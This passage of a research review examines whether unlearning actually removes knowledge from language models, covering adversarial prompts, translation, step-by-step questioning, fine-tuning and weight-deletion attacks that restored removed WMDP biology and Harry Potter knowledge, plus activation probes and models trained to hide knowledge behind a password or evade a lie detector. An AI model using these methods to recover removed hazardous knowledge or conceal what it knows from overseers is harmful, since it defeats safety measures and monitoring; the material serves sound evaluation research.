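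Translation did not help attackers much in the other TOFU study. Gupta and colleagues translated their 40 questions into seven languages and asked the four unlearned models without any attack. Only 33 of 1,116 replies, about 3 per cent, shared enough wording with the reference answer to count as leaks. The rate was 10 per cent in German and 5 per cent in Spanish, with no leaks in Arabic, Hindi or Japanese. The adversarial English prompts succeeded far more often, although their success was measured with a different kind of score.

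This is evidence that changing the language is not always enough. But it is limited, because the model had learned about the authors from English text, and Gupta and colleagues give no leak rate for the original model in the other languages. If the original would rarely have answered in Japanese, a rate of zero after unlearning is weak evidence that unlearning had any effect. Measuring overlap in wording can also miss a correct answer that is phrased differently. The test Lizzo and Heck used compares the probabilities of right and wrong answers, so it can detect a difference from the reference model even when neither model would state the fact.

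An attacker can also recover a removed fact through other facts. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) introduces a benchmark of questions that need several reasoning steps, and reports that removed facts leaked through alternative chains of reasoning. Some were easier to recover this way than with a direct question. As with Ana Keller's employer, an evaluator would need a retrained model to tell how much of this leakage comes from documents that nobody asked the developer to remove.

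### Methods tuned to the test

Thaker and colleagues argued in 2024 that the common unlearning benchmarks were weak measures of progress, partly because developers could fit their methods to the benchmarks' own queries. This can happen even when nobody intends to cheat. Suppose a developer tries 20 settings, each of which leaks on 5 per cent of all possible questions, and tests them all on the same 100 questions. If the settings leak independently, there is a 53 per cent chance that at least one leaks on at most one of the 100 questions. The developer will naturally keep that setting and report its score.

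A new set of questions would expose this kind of luck. But a removal method that works on only one form of question would also work on new questions of that form, so an evaluator has to change the form as well.

Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya (2026), in *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*, compared plain questions with attacks. They took the biology questions from WMDP and recorded the highest accuracy that any of several attacks achieved. They left out one automated attack because its prompts often gave away part of the answer. To measure collateral damage, they added 100 harmless biology questions close to the removed topic. These are the results for Llama 3 with eight billion parameters:

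| Method | Plain questions | Strongest attack | General knowledge | Harmless biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 69.1% | not given | 60.1% | 100% |
| RMU | 25.0% | 28.1% | 40.2% | 26% |
| ELM | 33.2% | 49.1% | 53.9% | 48% |
| NPO | 29.5% | 54.2% | 49.0% | 36% |
| SimNPO | 26.1% | 60.1% | 37.1% | 29% |
| OrthoGrad | 27.4% | 62.5% | 53.8% | 38% |

RMU and SimNPO look almost identical on plain questions, but under the strongest attack SimNPO's accuracy rises to 60.1 per cent while RMU's barely changes. A developer who relied on the plain questions would have no reason to prefer RMU, though the comparison doesn't show that anyone tuned SimNPO to those questions.

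RMU left this model scoring close to what guessing among four options would give on the harmless questions, and a model that can hardly answer any biology question is bound to resist attacks that ask for biology. The harmless questions are an imperfect measure, since a language model wrote them and no biologist checked them. The results on Zephyr-7B are better evidence for RMU. Its general knowledge score fell only from 58.7 to 57.6 per cent, and the strongest attack reached 36.4 per cent, compared with 65.9 per cent for the original model on plain questions. But its score on the harmless biology questions fell from 98 to 47 per cent.

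Attacks can also make a model answer less accurately. For SimNPO on Zephyr, accuracy was 45.6 per cent on plain questions and 41.4 per cent under the strongest attack. An evaluator looking for the worst case should therefore test plain questions as well as attacks.

### The Harry Potter case

Since 2023, researchers have repeatedly attacked the claim by Eldan and Russinovich (2023), in *Who's Harry Potter?*, that they had effectively erased a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model's ability to generate or recall Harry Potter content. Eldan and Russinovich had GPT-4 list about 1,500 names and expressions peculiar to the books, with an ordinary substitute for each. They then trained the Llama model to continue the original text roughly as it would have continued the version with substitutes. The final training took about one hour of graphics processor time, compared with more than 184,000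 hours to train the original model.

They tested the result on 300 prompts based on passages from the books. GPT-4 graded each completion by how much familiarity with the books it revealed, and the score fell from 0.290 to 0.007. They had also used GPT-4 to analyse completions when choosing their training settings, so the test was not fully independent.

Eldan and Russinovich reported some leaks. For instance, the model still listed Hogwarts first when asked for famous fictional schools. They warned that their evaluation might miss adversarial ways of extracting information, and released the model so that others could try to extract it.

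*Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs* (Lynch, Guo and colleagues, February 2024) reported a broader set of tests. Some results favoured the unlearning method. When the prompts were translated into Spanish and Russian, the unlearned model still showed less familiarity with the books than the original model, although the original model also did poorly in those languages. Prompts designed to bypass safety training raised the familiarity score only modestly.

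On trivia questions, by contrast, the unlearned model did slightly better than the original when giving short answers and nearly as well when choosing between two options. Lynch and colleagues suggest that the familiarity score favored the unlearning method, because a high score requires text full of Harry Potter terms and the training had taught the model to avoid those terms. The 300 prompts could not reveal this, since they all tested the same kind of continuation.

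*Soft Prompt Threats* (2024) describes an attack in which someone with the model's weights optimises the numerical vectors that represent the prompt. When prompted for Harry Potter's two best friends, the unlearned model output Sarah and Tom without the attack, and Ron Weasley and Hermione Granger with it.

The next re-test needed no optimisation. In *The Boy Who Survived*, Shostack (2024) ran the model on a 2019 iMac and discussed its replies to ten informal prompts. Two replies named Harry Potter. One of these correctly explained that a "muggle" is a non-magical person in the Harry Potter books, but said that Terry Pratchett wrote them. Shostack had just asked almost the same question and received no such answer, as one would expect when the model samples its replies.

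Ten prompts were enough to refute a claim of complete erasure, though too few to establish a leak rate. Shostack thinks it helped that he had not read the whole original paper before he started. If he had, he would have assumed that "muggle" was among the thousand or more terms the developers had dealt with, and he probably would not have tried it.

In April 2024, *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* added an example in Russian. The model that Eldan and Russinovich tested had described Harry Potter as a British actor, writer and director when asked in English who he was. When asked in Russian after unlearning, a model answered that he was a fictional character from J. K. Rowling's novels. This is compatible with the lower average familiarity that Lynch and colleagues found in Russian, since some questions can still elicit the knowledge when the average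 falls.

In *Harry Potter is Still Here!*, To and Le (2025) automated the search for such failures with a procedure they call LURK. They applied the 2023 method to four models and searched for token strings that brought out references to the books when added to a prompt. The figures below are the shares of prompts that produced at least one correct reference.

| Model | Original, plain prompt | Unlearned, plain prompt | Unlearned, with added string |
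|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 2.7B | 0% | 0% | 5.2% |
| Llama 2 7B | 32.7% | 0% | 8.4% |
| Llama 2 13B | 69.7% | 15.5% | 53.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.6% | 22.7% | 67.3% |

The search greatly increased the leak rate on the two models that already leaked on plain prompts. On Llama 2 7B, the size Eldan and Russinovich used, the rate rose only to about a quarter of the original model's. To and Le infer that the methods conceal knowledge rather than remove it, but they don't report the leak rate under attack for a model that never saw the books. The search's target reply also named Harry Potter, so the added strings may have supplied some of the knowledge they seemed to recover.

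In *Step-by-Step Reasoning Attack*, Sinha, Baser and colleagues (2025) used a helper model that still had the facts to break a question into steps and turn these into related questions for the unlearned model. Their abstract reports that 62.5 per cent of the generated prompts retrieved forgotten Harry Potter facts from a Llama model unlearned with a method they call WHP. Their detailed results, however, give 34 per cent for that combination, ranging from 27.5 per cent for direct questions to 40 per cent for indirect ones. Those results list 62.5 per cent for direct questions to a Llama model unlearned with another method, Opt-Out. WHP is a later variant from 2024, so none of these figures describes the model that Eldan and Russinovich released.

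The scoring makes even 34 per cent hard to interpret. Sinha and colleagues scored many of the replies by looking for keywords such as "Hogwarts", and some of their questions already contained that word. They also gave RMU a failure rate of 100 per cent, although the sample reply they print is a meaningless string of mostly animal names, which shows that the model was damaged rather than that it recovered a fact. At the other extreme, a method called UnStar leaked on 13 per cent of prompts to a Mistral model and on none of the indirect ones.

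Their transcripts are more convincing than the percentages. The model unlearned with Opt-Out refused to name the school where Harry joined Gryffindor house. But when asked which students were in Gryffindor during Harry's time there, it listed Ron Weasley, Hermione Granger and Neville Longbottom, and said the school was Hogwarts.

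## Do tests that change the model's weights settle the question?

An evaluator who has run out of prompts can change the model's weights instead. Usually, this means fine-tuning the unlearned model on a few examples and then repeating the original questions. Suppose the developer's model no longer names Norvane as Ana Keller's employer. The evaluator trains it briefly on ten documents about other people and firms, and it then names Norvane. Neither name appears in the documents, so the model must already have held the information, either as the deleted fact or as the two retained facts that together imply it.

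The speed of recovery matters because any model can learn a fact from documents that state it. If a model learned a subject from thousands of documents and regains it after training on ten, most of the subject was probably still in the weights.

These tests are relevant when a developer publishes the weights, when someone steals them, or when a service lets customers fine-tune a model they can't download. Some researchers also use them to estimate what undiscovered prompts might extract from a model whose weights stay private.

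### The RMU case

RMU, which redirects a model's internal activations when a removed topic comes up, resisted the prompt attacks on WMDP well in the studies by Jang and colleagues and by Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya. It did much worse when Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) changed the model's weights in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*. The original Zephyr-7B answered 64.4 per cent of WMDP's 1,273 biology questions correctly, and the public RMU version answered 29.9 per cent. Guessing would give 25 per cent. After fine-tuning on five examples from the forget set, the RMU version scored 62.4 per cent.

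Those five examples came from the removed material, so they could have retaught a little of it. Łucki and colleagues therefore also used ten examples from the retain set, which covers general biology and shares no documents with the forget set. The score rose to 61.6 per cent, restoring 92 per cent of the lost accuracy, while the general-knowledge score fell by less than two points. Feng and colleagues later mistakenly attributed the 62.4 per cent to five retain-set examples, but the correct retain-set figure is nearly as high.

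For comparison, the same study included a model trained with DPO (direct preference optimisation) to refuse questions about the topic. Refusal training does not try to remove knowledge, so this model shows the effect of suppression alone. The figures are accuracy on the biology questions.

| Change to the model | RMU | NPO | Refusal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| Fine-tuning on 5 forget-set examples | 62.4% | 47.4% | 57.3% |
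| Fine-tuning on 10 retain-set examples | 61.6% | 52.7% | 57.0% |
| Removing one direction per layer from the activations | 64.7% | 45.1% | 50.7% |
| Deleting a small share of the weights | 54.0% | 40.4% | 50.4% |

The last two rows involve no training. For RMU, deleting 0.9 per cent of the weights raised accuracy by 24 points. Deleting weights is unlikely to give a model new knowledge of biology, so this is good evidence that most of the knowledge was still there and that RMU had only blocked access to it.

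NPO resisted better than refusal training in every row except the first, where the two models barely differ. Łucki and colleagues see signs that NPO removes knowledge more deeply. But the NPO model had already lost six points of general knowledge before the attacks, so some of its resistance may come from damage that a few examples can't repair.

### Does fine-tuning set a ceiling on prompting?

If fine-tuning always recovered at least as much as the best prompt, an evaluator could use it to set an upper limit on what any prompt could extract. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested a version of this idea in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. They applied eight unlearning methods to Llama 3 8B, saved eight versions of the model during each method, and added one version released by other researchers. They ran five prompt attacks and six tampering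 attacks, which change the model's activations or weights, on each of these 65 models and measured how much each attack raised the score on WMDP's biology questions.

These results are for the best version from six of the methods. The conversation score is out of 10 and falls sharply when a model stops writing fluently.

| Method | Plain questions | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | Conversation score |
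|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70% | 75% | 71% | 7.8 |
| Representation rerouting, which redirects activations | 26% | 28% | 66% | 7.6 |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% | 7.6 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 6.8 |
| RepNoise, which pushes activations towards noise | 29% | 30% | 65% | 7.1 |
| GradDiff, which raises the error on the forget set | 25% | 27% | 67% | 1.3 |
| TAR, which trains against simulated fine-tuning | 28% | 29% | 36% | 1.2 |

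Tampering with the weights raised the score by 40 points against representation rerouting, while prompt attacks raised it by only two, so the method would seem almost perfect if judged by prompt attacks alone. Che and colleagues report that they could undo the best unlearning methods within 16 steps of fine-tuning, though their list of settings also includes some runs of 25 and 50 steps. A single step on 64 retain-set examples raised the score by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods.

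For each model, the comparison with prompting used the better of two kinds of fine-tuning, one that adjusts all the weights and one that trains a small set of added weights. Fine-tuning matched or beat the best of the five prompt attacks on 64 of the 65 models. The UK AI Security Institute then tried a private prompt attack that most of the research team could not see, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 models.

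Che and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning gives a conservative estimate of what prompting can achieve, and they are careful to call this an empirical finding. Feng and colleagues cite it as an upper bound, which is too strong. An attacker who can set the weights freely can do at least as well as one who can only write prompts, so two things do hold:

- best possible prompt ≤ best possible tampering
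- best tampering tried ≤ best possible tampering

Neither shows that the best tampering tried recovers more than the best possible prompt would. An evaluator who fine-tunes for 16 steps on one data set has tried a tiny share of the possible changes to the weights, and some untested prompt may recover more.

The data already contain exceptions. Five of the 65 models leaked more under the private attack than under fine-tuning, and in the table, prompting extracted more from the original model than tampering did. Even if the 65 models were independent draws from a population, the true exception rate could be as high as 15.5 per cent by the Clopper-Pearson formula. They are far from independent, since 64 come from eight training runs and all 65 started as the same Llama model.

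This pattern also depends on the task. The Institute's own test of dangerous biology knowledge used different questions from WMDP. After Che and colleagues controlled for each model's ordinary WMDP score, the success of most tampering attacks on WMDP did little to predict how the model did on the Institute's test.

Tampering tests are still clearly useful as a warning. In this study, tampering raised ELM to 71 per cent but prompt attacks raised it only to 38 per cent, so an evaluator with only the prompt results might have thought the method fairly safe. Irrelevant Hindi text succeeded against ELM in the study by Jang and colleagues, which also suggests that it is not safe. Che and colleagues could also predict a model's worst result under prompting somewhat better when they added tampering results to the prompt results (the correlation rose from 0.77 to 0.83 with four predictors).

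### Newer methods and milder training

Later unlearning methods change less of the model, partly to avoid the damage that earlier ones caused. LUNAR retrains a single matrix in one layer so that the model answers "I don't know" to questions about the removed data. In July 2026 an independent researcher tested it on Llama 2 with seven billion parameters, using invented legal contracts as the data to remove. The unlearned model gave the right answer in about 5 per cent of single samples. For about 30 per cent of the questions, it gave the right answer at least once in 16 samples, so leak@k would already have revealed a problem. After the researcher trained the model with a reward for answers that resembled the reference answer, it was right in 60 per cent of single samples.

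The rise to 60 per cent is weaker evidence than it looks. The model never saw the reference answers, but the reward depended on them, so each reward indicated whether a guess was close. A model that had never seen the contracts could also improve this way if its guesses were occasionally right, and the researcher did not test such a model.

A second attack on the same model did not use the answers. The researcher compared the model's activations on questions it refused and questions it answered, then shifted the activations accordingly. This brought single samples to 45 per cent without access to the original model. That result is harder to explain unless LUNAR had left the information in place.

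In another informal test, the tester fine-tuned six unlearned versions of Llama 3 on grade-school mathematics problems, which can't have taught the models biology. The RMU version's score on the WMDP biology questions still rose from 28.1 to 69.5 per cent, close to the original model's 73.2, while its general knowledge fell slightly. For a version unlearned with a method called IDK-AP, the score rose only from 35.2 to 40.4 per cent.

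The GradDiff version's biology score in that test rose from 26.4 to 54.1 per cent, but its general knowledge score also rose, from 24.9 to 54.7 per cent. Before the mathematics training, this model had done about as well as guessing on every subject. The training may have repaired its ability to answer multiple-choice questions, so the result is weak evidence about whether GradDiff had removed any biology knowledge in particular.

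The tester read some of the answers that changed after a shift in the activations. The model's reasoning supported the correct option in only 40 to 47 per cent of them, and contradicted or didn't support it in the rest. A rise in multiple-choice accuracy therefore overstates how much usable knowledge has returned, even when the model certainly had the knowledge.

### Claims of resistance to tampering

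*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), by Rishub Tamirisa's team, introduced TAR, a method intended to make unlearning survive fine-tuning. During training, the developers repeatedly simulate an attacker who fine-tunes the model, and adjust the weights so that the attack fails. The published version's abstract describes safeguards that adversaries cannot remove "even after hundreds of steps of fine-tuning", and the team also reported resistance for up to 5,000 steps, with 28 different attacks.

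Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, repeated three of those attacks using the TAR team's code and released model. The TAR team had reported that two of the attacks failed completely and that the third raised accuracy on the WMDP biology questions to about 45 per cent. Qi and colleagues ran each attack five times, changing only the random seed, the number that fixes a program's chance choices. All the published figures fell within the range of their runs, but the best run of each attack exceeded 60 per cent accuracy, close to the original model's score.

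If an evaluator runs an attack once and it fails, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on its success rate is 1 − 0.05, or 95 per cent. Lowering that limit to 5 per cent takes 59 failed runs in a row, so running 28 attacks once each is a much weaker test than it may seem.

Small changes to the attack had similar effects. The attacks became more reliable with a standard training program in place of the developers' own. The developers had already reported that training a small set of added weights largely broke TAR, but they did not stress this in their claims. Even without fine-tuning, an early version of the TAR model scored above 45 per cent when Qi and colleagues put the questions in the model's usual chat format and read the answers from its full replies.

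TAR's developers then independently released a second version, which no longer had the weakness to the chat format. Both versions lost much of the original model's ordinary ability. On school mathematics problems, the first scored 1.5 per cent and the second 4.8 per cent, compared with 74.4 per cent for the original. The second version did worse than the first on harmless biology questions such as "What is microbiology?", which it often answered with nonsense.

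Qi and colleagues also looked at why some attacks failed. In the first steps of fine-tuning, TAR caused abnormally large updates that probably broke the model. When they adjusted the fine-tuning to avoid these updates, the attack succeeded consistently. So TAR seems to have made fine-tuning unstable while much of the knowledge stayed in the weights.

In the study by Che and colleagues, by contrast, TAR was the only method that mostly resisted fine-tuning, with only one of nine attacks gaining more than ten points. Their attacks ran for at most 50 steps, compared with 1,000 in the study by Qi and colleagues, so the length of training may explain much of the difference.

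*A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of longer training directly. The researchers applied six defences to four open-weight models and fine-tuned each defended model at three learning rates, for a total of 72 runs. Each run made three passes through 9,000 harmful examples. In every run the model was more harmful at the end than at release, by an average of 0.372 on a scale from 0 to 1. On Llama 3.1, at the highest learning rate, the defended models' final harmfulness scores were within 0.013 of the undefended model's.

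One of the defences, VAA, kept harmfulness low on Zephyr-7B throughout, and in several other runs the model became more harmful only as it lost general ability. The experiment trained models on examples of compliance with harmful requests and then measured their compliance, so it can't show that removed knowledge came back. It is still relevant to unlearning because it shows that a defence tested at one length of training may fail when training runs longer.

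Training a model specifically to resist fine-tuning makes its resistance to fine-tuning a less reliable guide to its resistance to prompting. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) reports that well-known attacks involving no fine-tuning worked on models with such defences. Success rates rose from below 10 per cent to between 16 and 96 per cent. An evaluator who assumed that other attacks could do no better than fine-tuning would have been badly wrong about these models. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* similarly argues that someone who runs an open-weight model may not need to change its weights, because altering prompts or activations takes fewer resources.

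Researchers have responded with broader tests and more limited claims. *TamperBench* (2026) collects tampering attacks, defences and scoring methods in one toolkit so that researchers can compare defences under the same conditions. Qi and colleagues recommend claims like the ratings for burglar-resistant safes, where a TL-15 rating means that an expert with a limited set of common tools could not open the safe in 15 minutes. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) instead filters dangerous material out of the data before the model is trained.

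### When the test supplies the answer

All these attacks are meant to show that unlearning failed, but they can also make successful unlearning look like a failure if they add the removed information back to the model. Feng and colleagues examined how much information the attacks add.

They began with a prompt attack on the RMU model. Łucki and colleagues had used an optimiser to find a string of about 100 tokens that raised accuracy on the biology questions from 29.9 to 53.9 per cent when placed in front of each question. Choosing one of four options takes 2 bits of information. Storing the right answers to 55 per cent of about 1,300 questions therefore takes

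1,300 × 2 × 0.55 ≈ 1,430 bits.

Each token in the string comes from a vocabulary of nearly 32,000, so the string can hold

100 × log₂ 32,000 ≈ 1,500 bits.

In principle, then, the string had room for every answer the model got right. It could have held fewer, since a model that knew 40 per cent of the answers and guessed the rest would score 55 per cent overall. Storing that 40 per cent takes about 1,040 bits.

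But having room for the answers doesn't mean the string contained them. The optimiser worked with only six of the questions, so it had no direct access to the answers to the others. It could have picked up some of them indirectly, because it also steered the model's activations towards those of the original model, which still contained the biology knowledge. The calculation shows only that the attack can't rule out injection, which is all Feng and colleagues claim.

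They then trained a copy of a small Llama 3.2 model on the WMDP biology test until it had memorised the questions, and used seven of them to optimise a string on that copy. When they placed the string before the questions given to the base model, which had not had the extra training, the base model's accuracy rose from 39.9 to 53.8 per cent. This model had not undergone unlearning, so the same rise of 13.9 points in a model that had would not prove that the unlearning had failed.

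Feng and colleagues conclude that an optimised prompt can inject knowledge. Their experiment fits that conclusion, but the prompt may also have helped the base model use knowledge of biology that it already contained. In the study by Che and colleagues, prompting raised the original Llama model's score by five points without using a copy that had memorised the test. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to optimise a second prompt on a copy that had not memorised the test and compare the gains.

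Fine-tuning can mislead in the same way, even on retain-set data. Feng and colleagues wrote 2,000 multiple-choice questions about TOFU's 200 invented authors, ten for each. They chose the model Phi-1.5 because it came out before TOFU existed, so it can't have learned about these authors. They fine-tuned it on 100, 200 or 500 of the questions and tested it on others that they say concerned different authors. Its accuracy on the test questions improved significantly, even though the fine-tuning should have taught it nothing useful for answering them.

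The model had presumably picked up patterns in how the questions were written or in the invented authors' biographies. Either would help it choose the right option for an author it had never read about. If Phi-1.5 had been an unlearned model, the same improvement would have looked like recovered knowledge.

Measured recovery also depends on the format of the questions and answers. With the optimised string, the RMU model scored 53.9 per cent when Feng and colleagues compared the probabilities of the letters A to D, but only 26.3 per cent when it had to write the answer out. Fine-tuning also restored accuracy much more for letters than for the text of the answers, especially with NPO. Models relearned from fewer examples when the fine-tuning data had the same format as the data used for unlearning. An evaluator who picks a different format may therefore see little recovery and wrongly conclude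 that the unlearning worked.

### The never-trained control

The remedy is to run the same attack on a model that never saw the data, which is the retrained model from the definition of recovery. The Phi-1.5 experiment did this too. In an invented example, fine-tuning on documents about other firms raises the share of answers in which the unlearned model names Norvane from 1 to 61 per cent. If the same fine-tuning raises the retrained model's share from 1 to 23 per cent, perhaps because that model becomes more likely to combine the two facts it retains, recovery is the difference, 38 points. If the retrained model also reaches 61 per cent, recovery is zero.

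To run the same attack on the retrained control model, the evaluator should repeat the optimiser's search with the same questions and number of steps. The optimiser tunes a string to one set of weights, so a string found on one model may do nothing on another. Reusing it would make the control appear to reveal too little and overstate how much data the attack recovered.

For fine-tuning, the control also provides a baseline for judging how quickly the unlearned model recovers the data. The evaluator can record both models' accuracy after 5, 10, 100 and 1,000 examples. If the unlearned model needs ten examples to reach the accuracy that the retrained model reaches after a thousand, the difference must come from something in the unlearned model's weights. Feng and colleagues suggest instead that evaluators set and disclose a limit on how much information an attack may inject. This would be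 useful where no control exists, but they admit that their measures of injected information are rough.

The control takes little compute to train for TOFU, but there is no version of Zephyr-7B trained without the dangerous biology in WMDP. Evaluators can still weaken the rival explanations by fine-tuning on unrelated material such as mathematics, checking that general ability hasn't risen too, and giving the original model the same training. The RMU case is convincing because mathematics problems, ten retain-set examples and the deletion of 0.9 per cent of the weights are unlikely to have all taught a model the same biology.

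A failed tampering attack is harder to interpret than a successful one, with or without a control. If fine-tuning affects the unlearned and retrained models equally, this shows only that the attack recovered nothing with that training length, data and seed. In the developers' own tests of TAR, two attacks failed, but five repeats overturned both results.

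## Do classifiers on internal activations show that information is gone?

An evaluator who holds the weights can also study the model's activations, the numbers each layer computes in predicting the next token, without changing the weights. Even if the name Norvane never appears in the output of the developer's model, its activations may still differ between prompts about people who work there and prompts about people who don't. The evaluator can train an activation classifier to detect such differences.

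To build such a classifier, the evaluator picks a layer and a position in the prompt, such as the last token of the question. They run the unlearned model on a few thousand questions with known answers and record the activations *h* at that point, along with a label for whether the person works for Norvane. The simplest classifier computes a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant, *w*·*h* + *b*, and outputs "yes" when the result is positive. Training adjusts *w* and *b* to reduce the errors on these examples and leaves the language model unchanged. The evaluator then tests the classifier on people who were not in the training examples. If Ana Keller were in the training examples, the classifier could learn her employer from the label, which would be another case of information injection.

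Even when a classifier finds the information, researchers still need to compare its result with a baseline from the retrained model. Failure shows only that this type of classifier, at this layer and with this data and training, did not find the information.

### An adversary that did no better than guessing

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, showed how misleading such a failure can be. In a study of fairness, they trained a small network to predict whether a tweet was positive or negative, and they wanted its internal representation to reveal nothing about the author's race, as inferred from location and wording. During training, a second network, the adversary, tried to predict race from the representation, and the first network learned to make it fail.

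Half of the tweets belonged to each group, so guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. After 50 passes through the data, the adversary's accuracy was 49.0 per cent. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the first network and trained a new classifier, with the same architecture as the adversary, on the same tweets. Its accuracy was 56.0 per cent, whereas guessing on 10,000 test tweets would almost never score above 52 per cent. On tweets not used in the adversarial training, accuracy was 59.7 per cent.

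The adversarial training had removed some information, since a classifier reached 64.5 per cent on a network trained without it. But the adversary's score did not indicate how much was left. The later classifiers also outperformed the adversary on gender and age, reaching 58.5 and 57.3 per cent. One likely reason is that the representation kept changing while the adversary learned, but was fixed by the time the later classifier was trained. Training against five adversaries at once lowered the later classifier's accuracy on race to 54.8 per cent, but with ten, the network could no longer learn its main task.

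### A proof about every linear classifier

A proof can rule out a whole family of classifiers without training any of them. *LEACE* (2023), by Nora Belrose and colleagues, does this for linear classifiers, which use only a weighted sum of the activations and a constant. It proves that if the average activations are the same for every class (for example, people who work for Norvane and people who don't), no linear classifier has a lower expected loss than the best constant predictor, which ignores the activations and always gives the same answer. This holds for every convex loss, including squared error and the usual training loss for classifiers.

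The proof takes three steps:

- For a convex loss, the average loss over a class is at least the loss on the average prediction for that class (Jensen's inequality).
- Because the classifier is linear, its average prediction for a class equals its prediction for the class's average activations.
- If all classes have the same average activations, that prediction is the same for all of them, so a constant predictor could make it too.

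No linear classifier can therefore do better than the best constant predictor. If the averages differ, some linear classifier beats every constant predictor under the usual training loss.

The LEACE procedure makes the averages equal while changing the activations as little as possible. For two classes, it removes at most one direction. Belrose and colleagues used it to remove gender from the way BERT, an older language model, represents short biographies. Linear classifiers could then do no better than guess the person's gender, while their accuracy at predicting profession fell only from 79.3 to 77.3 per cent. The averages come from a sample, so the theorem holds exactly for that sample and only approximately for new data.

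Suppose a layer has two activations, *x* and *y*, and the two classes are equally common. Norvane's staff produce the points (3, 0), (−3, 0), (0, 3) and (0, −3) equally often, and everyone else produces (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). Both classes average (0, 0), so the theorem applies. If Norvane's staff are labelled 1 and everyone else 0, always predicting 0.5 gives a mean squared error of 0.25. The linear predictor 0.5 + 0.1(*x* + *y*) gives 0.30, because it reduces the error on two of the Norvane points by less than it increases the error on the other two.

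But *x*² + *y*² is 9 for all of Norvane's staff and 1 for everyone else, so the quadratic rule "answer Norvane if *x*² + *y*² is above 5" is always right. The theorem still holds because this rule is not linear.

Even for linear classifiers, the theorem limits the loss and not the share of correct answers, so it covers less than its usual summary suggests. In the example, the line *x* + *y* = 2 separates two of the four Norvane points from all the other points. A classifier that uses this line is right 75 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for one that always gives the same answer. Ordinary training would not find the line, because it minimises a convex loss and so would set both weights to zero. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes a similar point about AUROC, the chance that a score ranks a random member of one class above a random member of the other. Even when the classes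 have equal averages, a linear score can have an AUROC other than 50 per cent.

The language model's later layers are also nonlinear, so they may be able to use information that a linear classifier can't. Belrose and colleagues therefore also apply the procedure at every layer in turn. When they removed part-of-speech information from a seven-billion-parameter LLaMA model this way, its prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text. Removing the same number of random directions left the loss at 0.69, so the model had relied heavily on what they removed. They conjecture that no practical edit can hide information from every nonlinear classifier while preserving the rest, unless one knows in detail how the data arose.

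### Changing the family of classifiers

A linear classifier can separate more complicated classes if it is given extra inputs computed from the original ones. In the example, adding *x*² + *y*² as a third number lets a flat plane separate the two classes. A kernel is a function that measures how similar two points are as if each had many such extra numbers, without computing those numbers. For a polynomial kernel, the extra numbers are products of the original ones, and the kernel's settings determine which products are included and how much weight they get.

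Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022), in *Kernelized Concept Erasure*, used kernels to try to erase gender from GloVe, a set of numerical representations of English words. Before erasure, every type of classifier they tried could tell male-associated from female-associated words more than 99 per cent of the time. These are the average accuracies after erasure with a polynomial kernel:

| Classifier used afterwards | Accuracy |
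|---|---|
| Polynomial kernel, same settings | 59% |
| Polynomial kernel, different settings | 98% |
| Gaussian kernel | 96% |
| Laplace kernel | 93% |
| Linear | 55% |
| Sigmoid kernel | 49% |
| Neural network with one hidden layer | 97% |

When Ravfogel and colleagues targeted a polynomial kernel for erasure, an evaluator who tested only that kernel, or only a linear classifier, would have thought that most of the information was gone. Testing the same kernel with different settings recovered almost all of it. A small neural network reached 97 per cent accuracy whichever kernel they used for the erasure, and combining several kernels did not prevent this.

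The 59 per cent figure was measured, not proved like the linear result. Ravfogel and colleagues found the erasure by optimisation, then trained another network to apply it to the original word representations, and either step could leave some information behind. With a Laplace kernel, the classifier the erasure targeted still reached 75 per cent.

### Low readings after RMU and NPO

Police examiners sometimes show a suspect the true detail of a crime among several invented ones and look for a stronger physical response to the true one. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) adapts this idea to activations. The model receives a multiple-choice question, and the method records the activations at the last token of each option. For questions that the model answers correctly when it has no reason to hide anything, the method subtracts the average activations of the wrong options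 from those of the right one, then averages these differences across questions to get a direction. For a new question, the method takes the option whose activations lie furthest along that direction as the one the model recognises.

The method's accuracy depends heavily on the layer. When a prompt told a Gemma model to give wrong answers, the method still found the right option 85 per cent of the time at layer 24 of 43, but did little better than its baseline in the early and late layers. The baseline is the method's accuracy on questions the model never knew, which is usually somewhat above the 25 per cent expected from guessing. It partly substitutes for a comparison with a model retrained without the removed data. For a model that outside researchers had trained to hide its knowledge unless the prompt contained a password, the method found the right option 93 per cent of the time, against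 a baseline near 30 per cent.

After unlearning, the results on WMDP questions were much lower:

| Model | Method | Before | After | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | RMU | 85% | 39% | 35% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | RMU | 85% | 36% | 35% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | NPO | 85% | 38% | 35% |
| Zephyr-7B | RMU | 91% | 46% | not given |
| Zephyr-7B | NPO | 91% | 51% | not given |

For Gemma and Qwen, the remaining differences from the baseline are within the margin of error, although Gemma's 95 per cent interval reaches 49 per cent. Dingeto calls the NPO result on Zephyr a partial drop.

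Dingeto counts knowledge as erased if no prompt, password or trigger brings it back, and accepts that light fine-tuning can restore some of it. That caveat matters for RMU, because fine-tuning on ten retain-set examples restored most of the lost biology accuracy in tests by Łucki and colleagues. A baseline reading is therefore evidence that the activations no longer mark the right option in the usual way, which is a weaker conclusion than Dingeto's suggestion that the knowledge is gone. In another of Dingeto's experiments, a model trained to evade the method had a baseline reading but still answered 71 per cent of questions correctly when the prompt contained a trigger.

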